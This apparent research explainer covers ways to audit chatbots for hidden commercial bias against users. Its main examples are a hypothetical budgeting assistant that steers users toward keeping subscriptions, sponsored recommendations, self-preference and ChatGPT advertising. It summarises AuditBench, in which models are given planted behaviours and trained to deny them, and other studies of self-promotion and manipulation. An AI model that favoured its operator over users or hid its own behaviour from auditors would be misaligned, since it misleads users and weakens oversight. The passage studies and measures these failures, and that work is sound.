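| Start paying for the operator's product? | Fewer "yes" | More "yes" |
| Start paying for the unrelated company's product? | Fewer "yes" | None |

Suppose that "yes" is the right answer for half the users in each row, and that the assistant tells 68% of the operator's customers and 60% of the unrelated company's customers to keep their product. The figure for the operator's customers is 18 points above the correct 50%. The status-quo lean accounts for ten of those points and the operator's interest for the other eight. If the two leans add together, the assistant would recommend starting the operator's product to 48% of users and the unrelated product to 40%.

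The test should also control for wording. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that language models have a systematic bias toward "yes" or "no" that people do not show, so half the requests should ask "Should I cancel?" and half should ask "Should I keep it?".

The same article reports that models prefer inaction even more strongly than people do. This omission bias is distinct from a preference for the status quo, and *CogBias* (2026) credits experiments by Ritov and Baron in 1992 with separating the two in people. To separate them in a model, the auditor could describe a subscription that lapses unless the user renews it. A preference for the status quo would favour renewing, while omission bias would favour letting it lapse.

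Comparing advice about the operator's product with advice about an unrelated one can also hide a bias learned through optimisation. A/B tests might favour an assistant that generally tells people to keep what they have, because this retains subscribers. The assistant would then give the same advice about any company's subscription, and testers would attribute the whole effect to status quo bias.

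### Comparing versions before and after retention tuning

An assistant that learned to say "keep" from retention training may still say it when told the operator earns nothing. The basic paired test would then measure a tilt of zero.

The auditor can instead keep the prompt fixed and change the model, sending each request to versions from before and after the retention tuning. The sample-size formula for pairs still applies. El and Zou compared models this way and found that training on simulated customers changed how often sales pitches misrepresented products.

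*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a series of real products on which someone could run the test. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, the company compared each new version with its predecessor in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight versions tested increased both the breadth of user engagement, by up to 8.8%, and its depth, by up to 19.4%.

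Nie and colleagues also tracked reply length, emojis, positive sentiment, preachiness and unnecessary refusals. None of the main measures they list would show whether a character had become less willing to let a user leave or to suggest another service. Someone with access to the old versions could find out by sending each the same messages. These are entertainment chatbots, so the results might not apply to advice.

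Besides changing the engagement training between versions, Meta added safety examples and the ability to generate images, either of which could have changed how the characters responded to a goodbye. The cleanest comparison would be between two copies of the same model trained on the same data, one with the engagement reward and one without.

Outsiders can do something similar with open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, used three sets of these copies to study why language models recommend brands other than the ones they name first. When asked to name a running shoe brand, models usually name Nike, but when asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick, they tend to choose Brooks. The largest change came when developers trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, which raised the probability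 of picking the recommended brand over the famous one by 11 to 24 percentage points.

In 260,000 pairs of answers used to train one series, Parikh found only three in which the better answer to a relevant question named the recommended brand, and one in which the worse answer did. An auditor searching this data for favoured brands would have found almost nothing, but comparing model versions revealed the shift and roughly when it happened. The timing is less certain for the smallest OLMo model, whose sampled answers changed at a later stage.

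Parikh suspects the preferences came from the other language models that helped decide which answers were better. In the one series with a single judge, GPT-4o, training moved the picks 8 points towards brands the current GPT-4o recommends. Brooks presumably pays none of these developers, so this is not self-serving bias. But if a judge favoured its own maker's products, training might pass on that preference in the same way.

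A comparison between versions also needs a check on the test itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. The method it adapts also included cases with a known effect, to confirm that the test could detect one.

If the test finds no tilt, the auditor still has to show that the test could have detected one large enough to matter. Suppose the two answers differ in 10% of 1,960 pairs, with no net shift. The 95% confidence interval for the shift would run from −1.4 to +1.4 percentage points. An auditor who had decided beforehand that a shift of less than two points was acceptable could reasonably pass the product.

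### Comparing companies that earn money differently

An auditor who cannot access earlier versions can instead compare products from companies with different business models. A chatbot funded by advertising might favour advertisers more than one funded by subscriptions would. For example, De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative replies to users' goodbyes in five commercial companion apps but none in Flourish, a public benefit corporation's app.

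Comparisons between companies' advisers are hard to interpret because the companies differ in much more than what they stand to gain. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked for shopping advice, ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as which phone it would buy, in 79% of the answers that recommended products. Gemini did so in 7%, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in 2%. This could reflect how each company makes money, but a difference in house style would explain it just as well. The preference for American brands that Rienecker and colleagues found in GPT and Gemini could also look like commercial favouritism to an auditor who tested only American products.

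Following one company as its business model changes would be more informative. An auditor with answers from before and after OpenAI extended ChatGPT advertising to 31 European markets in August 2026 could compare those markets with others where advertising stayed the same. Suppose recommendations of advertisers' products rose from 20% to 26% in the new markets and from 20% to 22% elsewhere. The extra four points would be evidence that the advertising had affected the advice. But if OpenAI used the same newly trained model everywhere, a bias in that model would appear in both groups and the comparison would not reveal it.

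### Asking about rivals

An auditor can also ask each company's model the same question about competing products. Parikh asked 102 models to recommend an AI assistant. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. The auditor needs the other companies' answers to see how often a model with no stake in Claude would recommend it.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) shows how an auditor without such tests could mistake a shared taste for self-preference. It reanalysed experiments in which language models chose between product descriptions written by people and by other models. GPT-4 favoured its own descriptions, but all five models in the experiment chose them 77 to 95% of the time. Once the reanalysis allowed for how attractive each writer's text was to everyone, and how much each model liked machine-written text in general,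 the average preference for a model's own text was only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

The 77-point gap for Claude is much too large to dismiss in this way, but it need not come from a commercial motive. The companies' models did not favour their makers' other products. Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. Search advertising is Google's main source of revenue, so if the pursuit of revenue had shaped these recommendations, we would most expect to see it in search.

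Self-identification is a more likely explanation, and auditors can test it by changing the name in the model's instructions. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the safety of a hospital chatbot on a seven-point scale. When they told it that it was ChatGPT, it rated the GPT-powered version 4.77 and the Gemini-powered version 4.61. When they told it that it was Gemini, it rated the GPT-powered version 4.57 and the Gemini-powered version 5.12. In 20 of 24 such tests on job candidates, security software and medical chatbots, the models significantly favoured the option associated with their assigned identity.

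A paired test can change only the name the model is given. If an auditor told Claude that it was Gemini and it still recommended Claude, the preference would be more likely to come from its training on Anthropic's product. If it recommended Gemini instead, the preference would follow the name, as it did for GPT-4o. Real customers would get biased advice either way, but the operator could remove a bias that followed the name by editing the model's instructions.

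### Which tools uncover planted behaviours

All these tests require the auditor to suspect a particular bias. Auditors also need methods for finding biases nobody has thought of, and it is hard to judge how well such methods work without knowing which hidden biases a model has. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by planting behaviours in models and having an AI investigator look for them.

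Researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours. Some of these behaviours are close to self-serving bias, including a subtle habit of self-promotion and a secret aim of making the user emotionally attached. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on fictional documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its behaviour, which gave 56 models in all.

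The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automated prompts for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
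| Chat, plus many automated prompts that make the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many automated prompts that force the target's opening words | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus altering the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another model to generate a wide range of prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator often neglected these techniques, and in two-thirds of the runs where plain-text continuation was available, it never tried it.

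Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models but never matched the best prompting tools. Trying to make models more honest hindered the investigation because they often confessed to faults they did not have, which gave the investigator false leads. Auditors should therefore be wary of treating a chatbot's admission of commercial bias as evidence.

The investigator could reliably identify self-promotion, flattery and emotional bonding through ordinary chat, because the models showed them in everyday answers. This is encouraging for detecting overt attempts to keep users. Behaviours that depended on who the user was were harder to find. For example, ordinary chat rarely revealed that one model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. When the investigator could make the model write users' messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator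 identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it. The same technique might expose a chatbot that had learned to manipulate only its most susceptible users.

How the researchers trained a model affected the success rate as much as the tools did. Across all tools, the rate averaged 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that real problems could be even harder to find, because a behaviour that develops gradually may leave more diffuse traces in a model than one researchers plant directly.

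The budgeting assistant would be hard for such an investigator to catch. It gives the right advice seven times in eight, its errors look like ordinary misjudgements, and it has no secret that questioning could reveal. The investigator would probably suspect it only after reading many conversations about cancelling.

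## Tests that infer the adviser's aims from its errors and choices

Many auditors cannot change an adviser's stake. A consumer group might obtain thousands of the budgeting assistant's conversations about cancelling, and records of how the users fared afterwards, but have no access to the assistant's instructions or to older versions of the model. The group could still check which way the mistakes go, what goals would explain the advice, how borderline users fared, and whether an adviser with a different stake agrees. These methods come from economics and research on discrimination, and their use on chatbots is still mostly a proposal.

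### Which way the mistakes go

Honest mistakes about cancelling should hurt the operator about as often as they help it. Suppose an auditor compares the assistant's advice with a user-benefit benchmark and finds 40 mistakes. In 30 of them, the assistant told someone to keep a subscription they should have dropped. If each mistake were equally likely to go either way, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

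p = 2 × [C(40, 30) + C(40, 31) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.002,

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to pick k mistakes out of 40. Luck is therefore a poor explanation. Milder tilts take much more checking. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 60:40 split, the auditor needs about 200 mistakes, or 2,000 conversations if the assistant is wrong one time in ten.

The calculation assumes that the assistant had equal opportunities to err in each direction. It can wrongly say "keep" only to people who should cancel, just as the Zurich dentists could only overtreat a patient with healthy teeth. In these two samples of 400 users, counting mistakes gives the wrong answer both times:

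| Users in the sample | Wrong "keep" | Wrong "cancel" | Tilted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 should cancel, 100 should keep | 30 (10% of 300) | 10 (10% of 100) | No |
| 100 should cancel, 300 should keep | 18 (18% of 100) | 18 (6% of 300) | Yes |

Comparing error rates fixes this only if both groups contain equally difficult cases. The clumsy but honest assistant misjudges each user's gain by $5 either way, so it errs only with users who are within $5 of the dividing line, and it gets half of them wrong. If 60 users are just above the line and 20 are just below it, the assistant will again make 30 mistakes in the operator's favour and 10 against, even if equal numbers of users should keep and cancel overall. The auditor has to compare users who are equally close to the line.

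An honest adviser might also prefer the less harmful mistake. If cancelling deletes years of records, so that wrongly leaving does the user three times as much harm as wrongly staying, the adviser should recommend leaving only when it is at least 75% sure that leaving is right. Most of its mistakes could then favour the operator even though it is trying to protect the user.

The flight experiment by Wu and colleagues is the closest published use of this idea on language models. They assigned sponsorship to airlines at random, which gave the models equal opportunities to err for and against the sponsor. An adviser that only passed on information should therefore have described the sponsored flight as the better one at most half the time. Among replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, Grok 4.1 Fast described it as better in 95% and Qwen-3 Next in 66%. A score below 50% doesn't show that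 a model is unbiased, because the sponsored flight cost far more and should usually have been described as the worse one. The sponsorship was in the prompt, so these results concern prompted bias.

A company might also game a rule about mistakes. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, work out when a regulator who sees only a product's results could design terms that deter every company that breaks a rule but none that obey it. One condition is that mixing two products that break the rule must never produce one that complies. A requirement that mistakes for and against the operator be roughly equal in number fails this condition. A company could balance the totals by sending half its users to an assistant that wrongly tells them to stay and half to one that wrongly tells them to leave. Limiting only the share of mistakes that favour the operator would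 close this loophole.

### What goals would explain the advice

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. The version that suits advisers allows for mistakes. Caplin and Martin (2011), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, ask whether someone with limited information is making the best use of it. Their condition, "no improving action switches", requires that for every recommendation a and every alternative b,

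Σ P(a, ω) u(a, ω) ≥ Σ P(a, ω) u(b, ω).

Here ω is the true state of affairs, P(a, ω) is how often the adviser recommends a when ω is true, and u is the adviser's payoff. Both sums run over all possible states. In words, the adviser should not have been able to raise its average payoff by recommending b every time it recommended a.

An adviser can be wrong very often and still pass. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, apply the condition to an experiment in which people saw 100 balls and had to judge whether 49 or 51 were red. For the smallest reward, they gave these answers:

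| Answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "49" | 37% of all trials | 20% |
| "51" | 30% | 13% |

A third of the answers were wrong, but changing every "49" to "51" would have lowered the score from 37% correct to 20%. The participants' choices are therefore consistent with trying to be right.

The condition does rule out some behaviour. For example, suppose the better of two prizes is behind the left-hand door 80% of the time, and someone picks each door half the time regardless of where the prize is. No preference between the prizes explains these choices, because the person would get their preferred prize more often by always choosing the same door.

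For the budgeting assistant, let the payoff from "cancel" be the user's gain g and the payoff from "keep" be λ × $20. The condition then sets two limits:

average g of users told to keep ≤ λ × $20 ≤ average g of users told to cancel.

When λ is 0.25 and g varies evenly from −$20 to $20, users told to keep have an average g of −$7.50, and those told to cancel have an average of $12.50. The auditor can conclude only that λ lies between −0.375 and 0.625. That range includes zero, so the auditor can't distinguish the biased assistant from one that gives weight only to users' interests.

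Sorting users into narrower groups tightens the limits on λ. If the assistant tells everyone with a gain of $4 to $5 to stay, λ must be at least 0.225, because the average gain in that group is $4.50. If it tells everyone with a gain of $5 to $6 to leave, λ is at most 0.275.

The auditor must sort users only by information the assistant had. Suppose an honest assistant often misjudges g by $5, and the auditor sorts users by the true g. The assistant tells some users who would gain $3 to stay, which seems to require a λ of at least 0.15. It also tells some users who would lose $3 to leave, which seems to require a λ of −0.15 or less. No value fits both, but the contradiction comes from the assistant's ignorance rather than its goals.

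Language models may not have stable goals for these tests to find. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that their revealed-preference results change with the prompt, subject, model and version. It recommends treating such results as a diagnosis of one trained system, not as proof that it has consistent preferences. An estimate of λ from questions about cancelling might not predict what the same assistant says about upgrading.

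### Weighing the user against the company

A regression can estimate the weights directly if the amounts at stake vary from case to case. In one of their flight experiments, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the commission rate, then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (rival's price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission.

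The commission is the rate multiplied by the sponsored flight's price. A large β means that the model takes more account of what the extra cost means to the user, and a large γ means that it responds more to the company's income. α captures any preference for the sponsored flight that depends on neither. These are four of the results for models that reasoned before answering, with α shown as a recommendation rate:

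| Model | Baseline (α) | Weight on the user (β) | Weight on the company (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.09 | 2.57 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.00 | −0.12 | −0.35 |

The ratio γ/β is similar to λ, and is almost zero for Gemini and about 0.3 for Llama and Qwen. It is useful for ranking models, but it is not an exchange rate between the user's dollars and the company's, because the formula divides the user's extra cost by their wealth.

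The ratio is not meaningful for Grok because both of its weights are negative. Grok's baseline is at the maximum, and as Wu and colleagues point out, a model that nearly always recommends the sponsored flight has no room to respond to a larger commission. An auditor who looked only at the negative γ would therefore conclude that Grok resists commissions, when it is the most biased model in the table.

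Outside the laboratory, an auditor could fit the same formula to real recommendations if sellers paid different commissions and the auditor knew the rates. But sellers of worse products may offer higher commissions to compensate. If they do, the regression would mix the effect of the commission with the effect of quality.

### How borderline users fare

The economist Gary Becker suggested judging lenders by how their loans turn out instead of by how many they approve. If a bank earns more on its loans to Black borrowers than on loans to white borrowers, it may be holding Black applicants to a stricter standard. This "outcome test" has become one of the most popular ways to look for discrimination, according to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024).

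For advice, the outcome is how well each recommendation served the user. Suppose a travel chatbot recommends a commission-paying hotel whenever that hotel has at least a 40% chance of suiting the traveller better than its rival. When the sponsored hotel barely meets that threshold, it will suit the traveller better 40% of the time. When it narrowly misses and the chatbot recommends the rival, the rival will suit the traveller better 60% of the time. With an unbiased chatbot, both figures would be 50%.

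The comparison has to be between borderline travellers, because averages can point the wrong way. Consider 100 travellers who use the same tilted chatbot:

| Travellers | Chance that the sponsored hotel suits them better | Chatbot recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | Sponsored hotel |
| 25 | 45% | Sponsored hotel |
| 25 | 30% | Rival |

The chatbot gave 25 people the wrong recommendation for the sake of a commission, but 50 easy cases raised the average for its sponsored recommendations. These suit 78% of the people who get them, while the others suit 70%, so an auditor comparing the averages would conclude that the chatbot was being too strict with the sponsored hotel.

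Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show how severe it can be with two hypothetical groups of drivers. Police search 71% of the first group and find contraband in 39% of those searches, compared with 64% and 44% for the second. The police could be searching the first group on weaker suspicion, requiring a 30% chance of contraband against 35% for the second. But the figures fit equally well if the police require only a 25% chance for the second group, in which case the bias is against that group. Simoiu and colleagues propose estimating each group's search threshold and spread of risk together, and they did so for 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. Their method depends on assumptions about the shape of that spread.

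A company's own A/B tests could locate borderline users more directly. Suppose it randomly assigns users who ask about cancelling to two versions of the budgeting assistant, one that says "keep" to 60% of them and one that says it to 62.5%. If everyone follows the advice and the second group ends up 11.25 cents a month worse off on average, the whole loss falls on the 2.5% whose advice changed. They lose an average of $4.50 a month each (11.25 cents divided by 0.025), which implies a λ of about 0.225. The calculation works only if the second version never says "cancel" to someone the first would have told to keep the subscription. Reliably detecting such a small average loss would also take around 54,000 users in each group.

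Someone outside the company could ask the chatbot the same question many times for each user and treat users who keep getting different answers as borderline. This is also only a proposal, and answers can change because the wording of the reply is random, even when the model's underlying estimate is far from the threshold.

The outcome test is most developed for platforms that rank products. *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2024) applied it to Amazon's daily page of about 50 discounted e-books over 76 days in 2022. Books that Amazon published appeared at position 17.5 on average, against 26.5 for the rest. At the same position, and after adjusting for price, Amazon's books sold 50% fewer copies, which suggests that Amazon ranked them higher than demand justified. The sales figures are estimates and may be less accurate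 for Amazon's own titles, nearly all of which subscribers could borrow.

In simulations, this test gave the right answer 98% of the time, compared with 78% for a method that compares products with similar observable characteristics. Haupt (2026), in *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, also argues for outcome tests because they check whether a platform treats its own products as it treats comparable ones from other sellers. Outcome tests can still miss a slight bias. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) explains that an unbiased ranker's fifth choice may be clearly better than its sixth, and a small amount of favouritism can go undetected within that gap. The gap shrinks as the list gets longer, so the test should work better on a page of 50 books than on a chatbot's two suggestions.

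Chatbots also lack a natural equivalent of sales data. Sales would be a bad measure if the chatbot had talked people into buying. Satisfaction ratings are not much better, since most people misled by Sabour and colleagues' manipulative advisers called them helpful. The auditor needs to know whether the hotel suited the guest or whether the former subscriber managed without the app, and it could take decades to learn whether a pension was a good choice.

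### Asking an adviser with a different stake

A second adviser can expose the first adviser's bias if the two have different incentives. Suppose a rival's assistant earns money when people leave the budgeting app, and recommends cancelling whenever a user's gain from cancelling is above −$5. The app's own assistant recommends it only when the gain is above $5. When the two assistants agree, their advice is right. They disagree about the 25% of users whose gain is between −$5 and $5, and the disagreement tells those users that they need independent advice.

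If the second assistant had the same stake as the first, the two would always agree, and both would be wrong for 12.5% of users. Krishna and Morgan reach a similar conclusion in *A Model of Expertise* (2001), which extends the theory of cheap talk to two well-informed experts who speak in turn. In their model, consulting both experts never helps if they are biased in the same direction, and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions.

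Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) shows that even very biased experts can reveal everything they know when a decision has more than one dimension. Suppose a savings app gains when its users save too much but has no stake in how risky their investments are, while an investment platform gains when they take too much risk but has no stake in how much they save. A user can ask the app about risk and the platform about how much to save, and neither has a reason to mislead. Battaglini shows that a similar approach usually works when each adviser has a stake in both questions, if the user asks each one about a combination of the two on which their interests match. The result assumes that both advisers know the truth and that the user knows each adviser's bias, so it doesn't apply directly when a bias is covert.

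Real chatbots may be too alike for this to work well. Suppose the app's assistant and its rival have both learned from the same enthusiastic reviews to overestimate the value of budgeting apps by $10 a month. The app's assistant now recommends leaving only when the true gain from leaving is above $15, and the rival only when it is above $5. Both wrongly tell users who would gain up to $5 to stay, although their stakes still conflict. Such shared errors are plausible, since all 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested overestimated salaries in AI jobs by more than salaries in other jobs. Shared business models have a similar effect. If every available assistant earns money from subscriptions, none has much reason to suggest doing without a subscription.

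Research on policing faces the same difficulty. One test compares how officers of different races treat drivers of each race, but Simoiu and colleagues note that it cannot detect discrimination when all officers are similarly biased.

Disagreement between two assistants also doesn't show how far each is from the right threshold. If they disagree about 25% of users, their thresholds are $10 apart, but each could be off by $5, or one could be correct and the other off by $10.

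### Self-interest or a sincere mistake?

These tests can all show that the budgeting assistant says "keep" until a user's gain reaches $5, but they cannot show why. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, show that a decision-maker's threshold is the sum of unmeasured legitimate costs, prediction errors and bias. The assistant's $5 threshold could therefore come from a weight on revenue, an underestimate of users' gains, or a legitimate cost that the auditor's benchmark omits. If the omitted cost is a $5 nuisance, such as moving a year's records to another app, the advice is correct.

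Better data on the same choices would not distinguish the three explanations, since all three predict the same advice for every user. Canay and colleagues prove that the outcome test can fail even when the researcher knows exactly how borderline cases turn out, and even when the unmeasured factors are unrelated to the groups being compared.

Revealed-preference tests can separate an agent's aims from its mistaken beliefs only by assumption. Caplin and Martin assume that decision-makers understand how their perceptions relate to the consequences of their choices. They warn that without some such restriction, a distorted view of reality could explain any behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a similar limit. If an analyst knows neither an agent's goals nor how hard it is for the agent to gather information,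 arbitrary combinations of the two can satisfy the tests.

The explanations come apart when the stake changes and nothing else does. Suppose everyone pays $20 for the budgeting app, but a phone's app store keeps $6 of that when someone subscribes through it. The operator then earns $20 from some users and $14 from others for the same service:

| Reason for the $5 threshold | Threshold when the operator earns $20 | Threshold when it earns $14 |
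|---|---|---|
| Gives revenue a weight of 0.25 | $5 | $3.50 |
| Underestimates gains by $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Allows for $5 of nuisance | $5 | $5 |

Only users with gains between $3.50 and $5, fewer than 4% of those who ask, would get different advice. The assistant must also be able to detect how each person subscribed, and the auditor has to compare people with the same g, because those who subscribe by phone may use the app differently. Chen and Tsai got this kind of variation from Amazon's stock-outs, while a paired test creates it deliberately.

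A bias that came from retention training could still look like a sincere mistake. Each subscriber counts once towards retention, whether the operator earns $20 or $14, so the threshold would stay at $5 for both groups. Researchers would have to vary the reward during training to connect that threshold with the company's interests.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Modeling Machine Learning*, using a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained it 400 times under each of three sets of penalties, which varied how much a missed case counted relative to a false alarm. The model's stated confidence shifted with the penalties, as it should if the model was minimising them. Only 1.3% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, and developers often compensate for such rarity by penalising missed cases more heavily. If the penalties offset the rarity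 exactly, a perfectly trained model would give an X-ray of average risk a score of 50%.

That score resulted from an incentive the model's developers had chosen, but anyone who read it as a probability would think the model had sincerely and badly overestimated the risk. A chatbot trained on retention could underestimate the gains from cancelling in the same way. Han and colleagues varied the weight on a retention-related reward when they trained Meta's assistant, but did not measure the direction of the errors in its advice.

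## Disclosure, separation of revenue from advice, and duties of loyalty

A company that wants to remove a bias like the budgeting assistant's has several options, and a regulator can require it to use them. It can disclose the adviser's stake to users, limit what influences the model by separating revenue from advice, or train the model on a different target. It can also be bound by a duty of loyalty, which constrains the company's own decisions. Lawmakers and professions mostly developed these remedies for human advisers and known conflicts of interest, so they are less suited to a bias that a model has learned and nobody has noticed.

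### Telling users about the stake

Disclosure leaves the advice alone and relies on the user to correct for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers who had examined the jars closely suggested a value to them. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. The researchers told some of the guessers about the incentive to push guesses up. To the nearest dollar, the averages were:

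| What the adviser was paid for | Adviser's suggestion | Participant's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Participants who knew about the incentive discounted the advice by about $3 more than those who didn't. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so disclosure made the guesses worse. The advisers gained from disclosure, and the participants it was supposed to protect earned less.

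Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may inflate their figures because they expect clients to discount them, or they may feel freer to mislead someone they have warned. The first reason could apply to a model trained on user behaviour, since larger claims would earn more reward if users discounted them. The second depends on the adviser having a conscience, so there is little reason to expect it to apply to a chatbot.

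Later experiments qualify the result. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found no significant effect in a similar game. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that disclosure lowered people's trust in advice but could make them more likely to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. This pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. Users may worry less about offending a chatbot, which would make this problem smaller.

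Disclosure works better when it deters advisers from accepting a conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it tended to avoid it. A company that had to publish its criteria for choosing between model versions might similarly drop any criteria that looked bad. Users' reactions could add to the pressure on the company. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a study of advertising embedded in chatbots' answers, found that participants who learned about the ads considered them manipulative and the answers less trustworthy.

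The evidence on disclosure in chatbots is discouraging so far. Neither a "Sponsored" label on books nor a vague disclosure of a bonus on index funds significantly reduced a persuasive chatbot's influence.

A company may have nothing specific to disclose about a learned bias. The budgeting company could truthfully tell users that it earns $20 a month if they stay, and that it picked this version of the assistant because more subscribers stayed. Users still wouldn't know whether to adjust the advice by $5 or by nothing. Telling them that the assistant wrongly recommends staying in 12.5% of cases would be useful, but a company that knew this could fix the assistant instead.

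### Keeping advertisers away from the answers

Separating revenue from advice is meant to stop payment from affecting the advice, so that users have no bias to correct for. Before it showed any ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". It also promised to label ads, keep conversations private from advertisers, and always offer a way to avoid ads.

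OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February, for adults on the free tier and on Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past responses to ads. Advertisers receive only totals, such as numbers of views and clicks. The ads are not supposed to affect the answers. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had had no impact on its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that the answers are independent of the ads, because users who could not detect a bias towards advertisers would have no reason to lose trust.

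OpenAI has repeated the promise about answers as it has expanded to other countries, but the rules around it have changed. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counts four changes between March and August, when the company began allowing some health and finance ads. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* places OpenAI's separate, labelled blocks at the "obvious" end of a range that runs to commercial content hidden in the answer. That format may also change, as OpenAI suggested in January that users might soon be able to question an ad directly. A user who asked a holiday cottage ad about the cottage's location would be getting advice from the ad itself, so a line around the ad would no longer separate advertising from advice.

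Outsiders can check where ChatGPT's ads appear much more easily than whether the ads affect its answers. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), an October article for the Brookings Institution, examines who sees ads on the free and low-cost tiers. The same researchers and Ro Encarnación had published an audit of the ads in August. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports the audit's main results. The researchers created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and races, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads, or about one for every 35 conversations.

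The ads were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI had promised. Accounts representing people with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. Each extra $1,000 of household income multiplied the odds by 0.98, so an account with $50,000 more income would have about 36% of the odds of an otherwise similar account. The researchers found no significant difference by race, but their sample was too small to rule one out. They could not tell why income mattered. Advertisers might have targeted poorer users, or accounts with different simulated incomes might have had different kinds of conversation.

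This audit could observe the ads but not what ChatGPT would have written if OpenAI had sold none. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* raises the same problem for users, who cannot check whether training has subtly biased answers towards a product. People on the free tier can turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages, so an auditor could run a partial test by sending the same questions from accounts with and without ads. If the answers differed, ads might be leaking into the model's input, but the test would miss a bias learned in training if both accounts used the same model.

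Investment banks provide evidence on how well separation works with human advisers. In 2003, large American banks agreed to separate the analysts who recommended shares from the bankers who sought business from the same companies. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that after the separation, analysts whose banks had ties to a company were no more likely than others to recommend its shares. However, they were still more reluctant to issue negative recommendations, a bias that is harder for clients to notice than excessive praise.

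### Why the barrier leaves retention alone

The budgeting assistant has no advertisers, so shielding its advice from them would not change its bias. The operator's interest affects the advice through A/B tests, which favour versions that keep people subscribed.

Advertising can strengthen the incentive to retain users even if the barrier works perfectly. Suppose each conversation with a free user costs the operator one cent. Without ads, a user who comes back more often costs more, unless they eventually subscribe. If ads bring in an average of three cents per conversation, each extra conversation makes a profit of two cents, regardless of which company paid for the ad. A version of the chatbot that flattered people into returning would be more profitable, even though no advertiser had influenced its answers. If the company also counted advertising revenue in its A/B tests, the tests could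 favour versions that steered conversations towards topics for which advertisers pay well.

The more a company depends on ads, the more this matters. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* argues that AI search will end up with Google's business model, and notes that advertising typically provides 80 to 90% of Google's revenue. In its January principles, OpenAI commits not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and to put users' trust and experience before revenue. But time spent is different from retention, because a chatbot can bring people back every day without keeping them for long. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it pays attention to whether people return.

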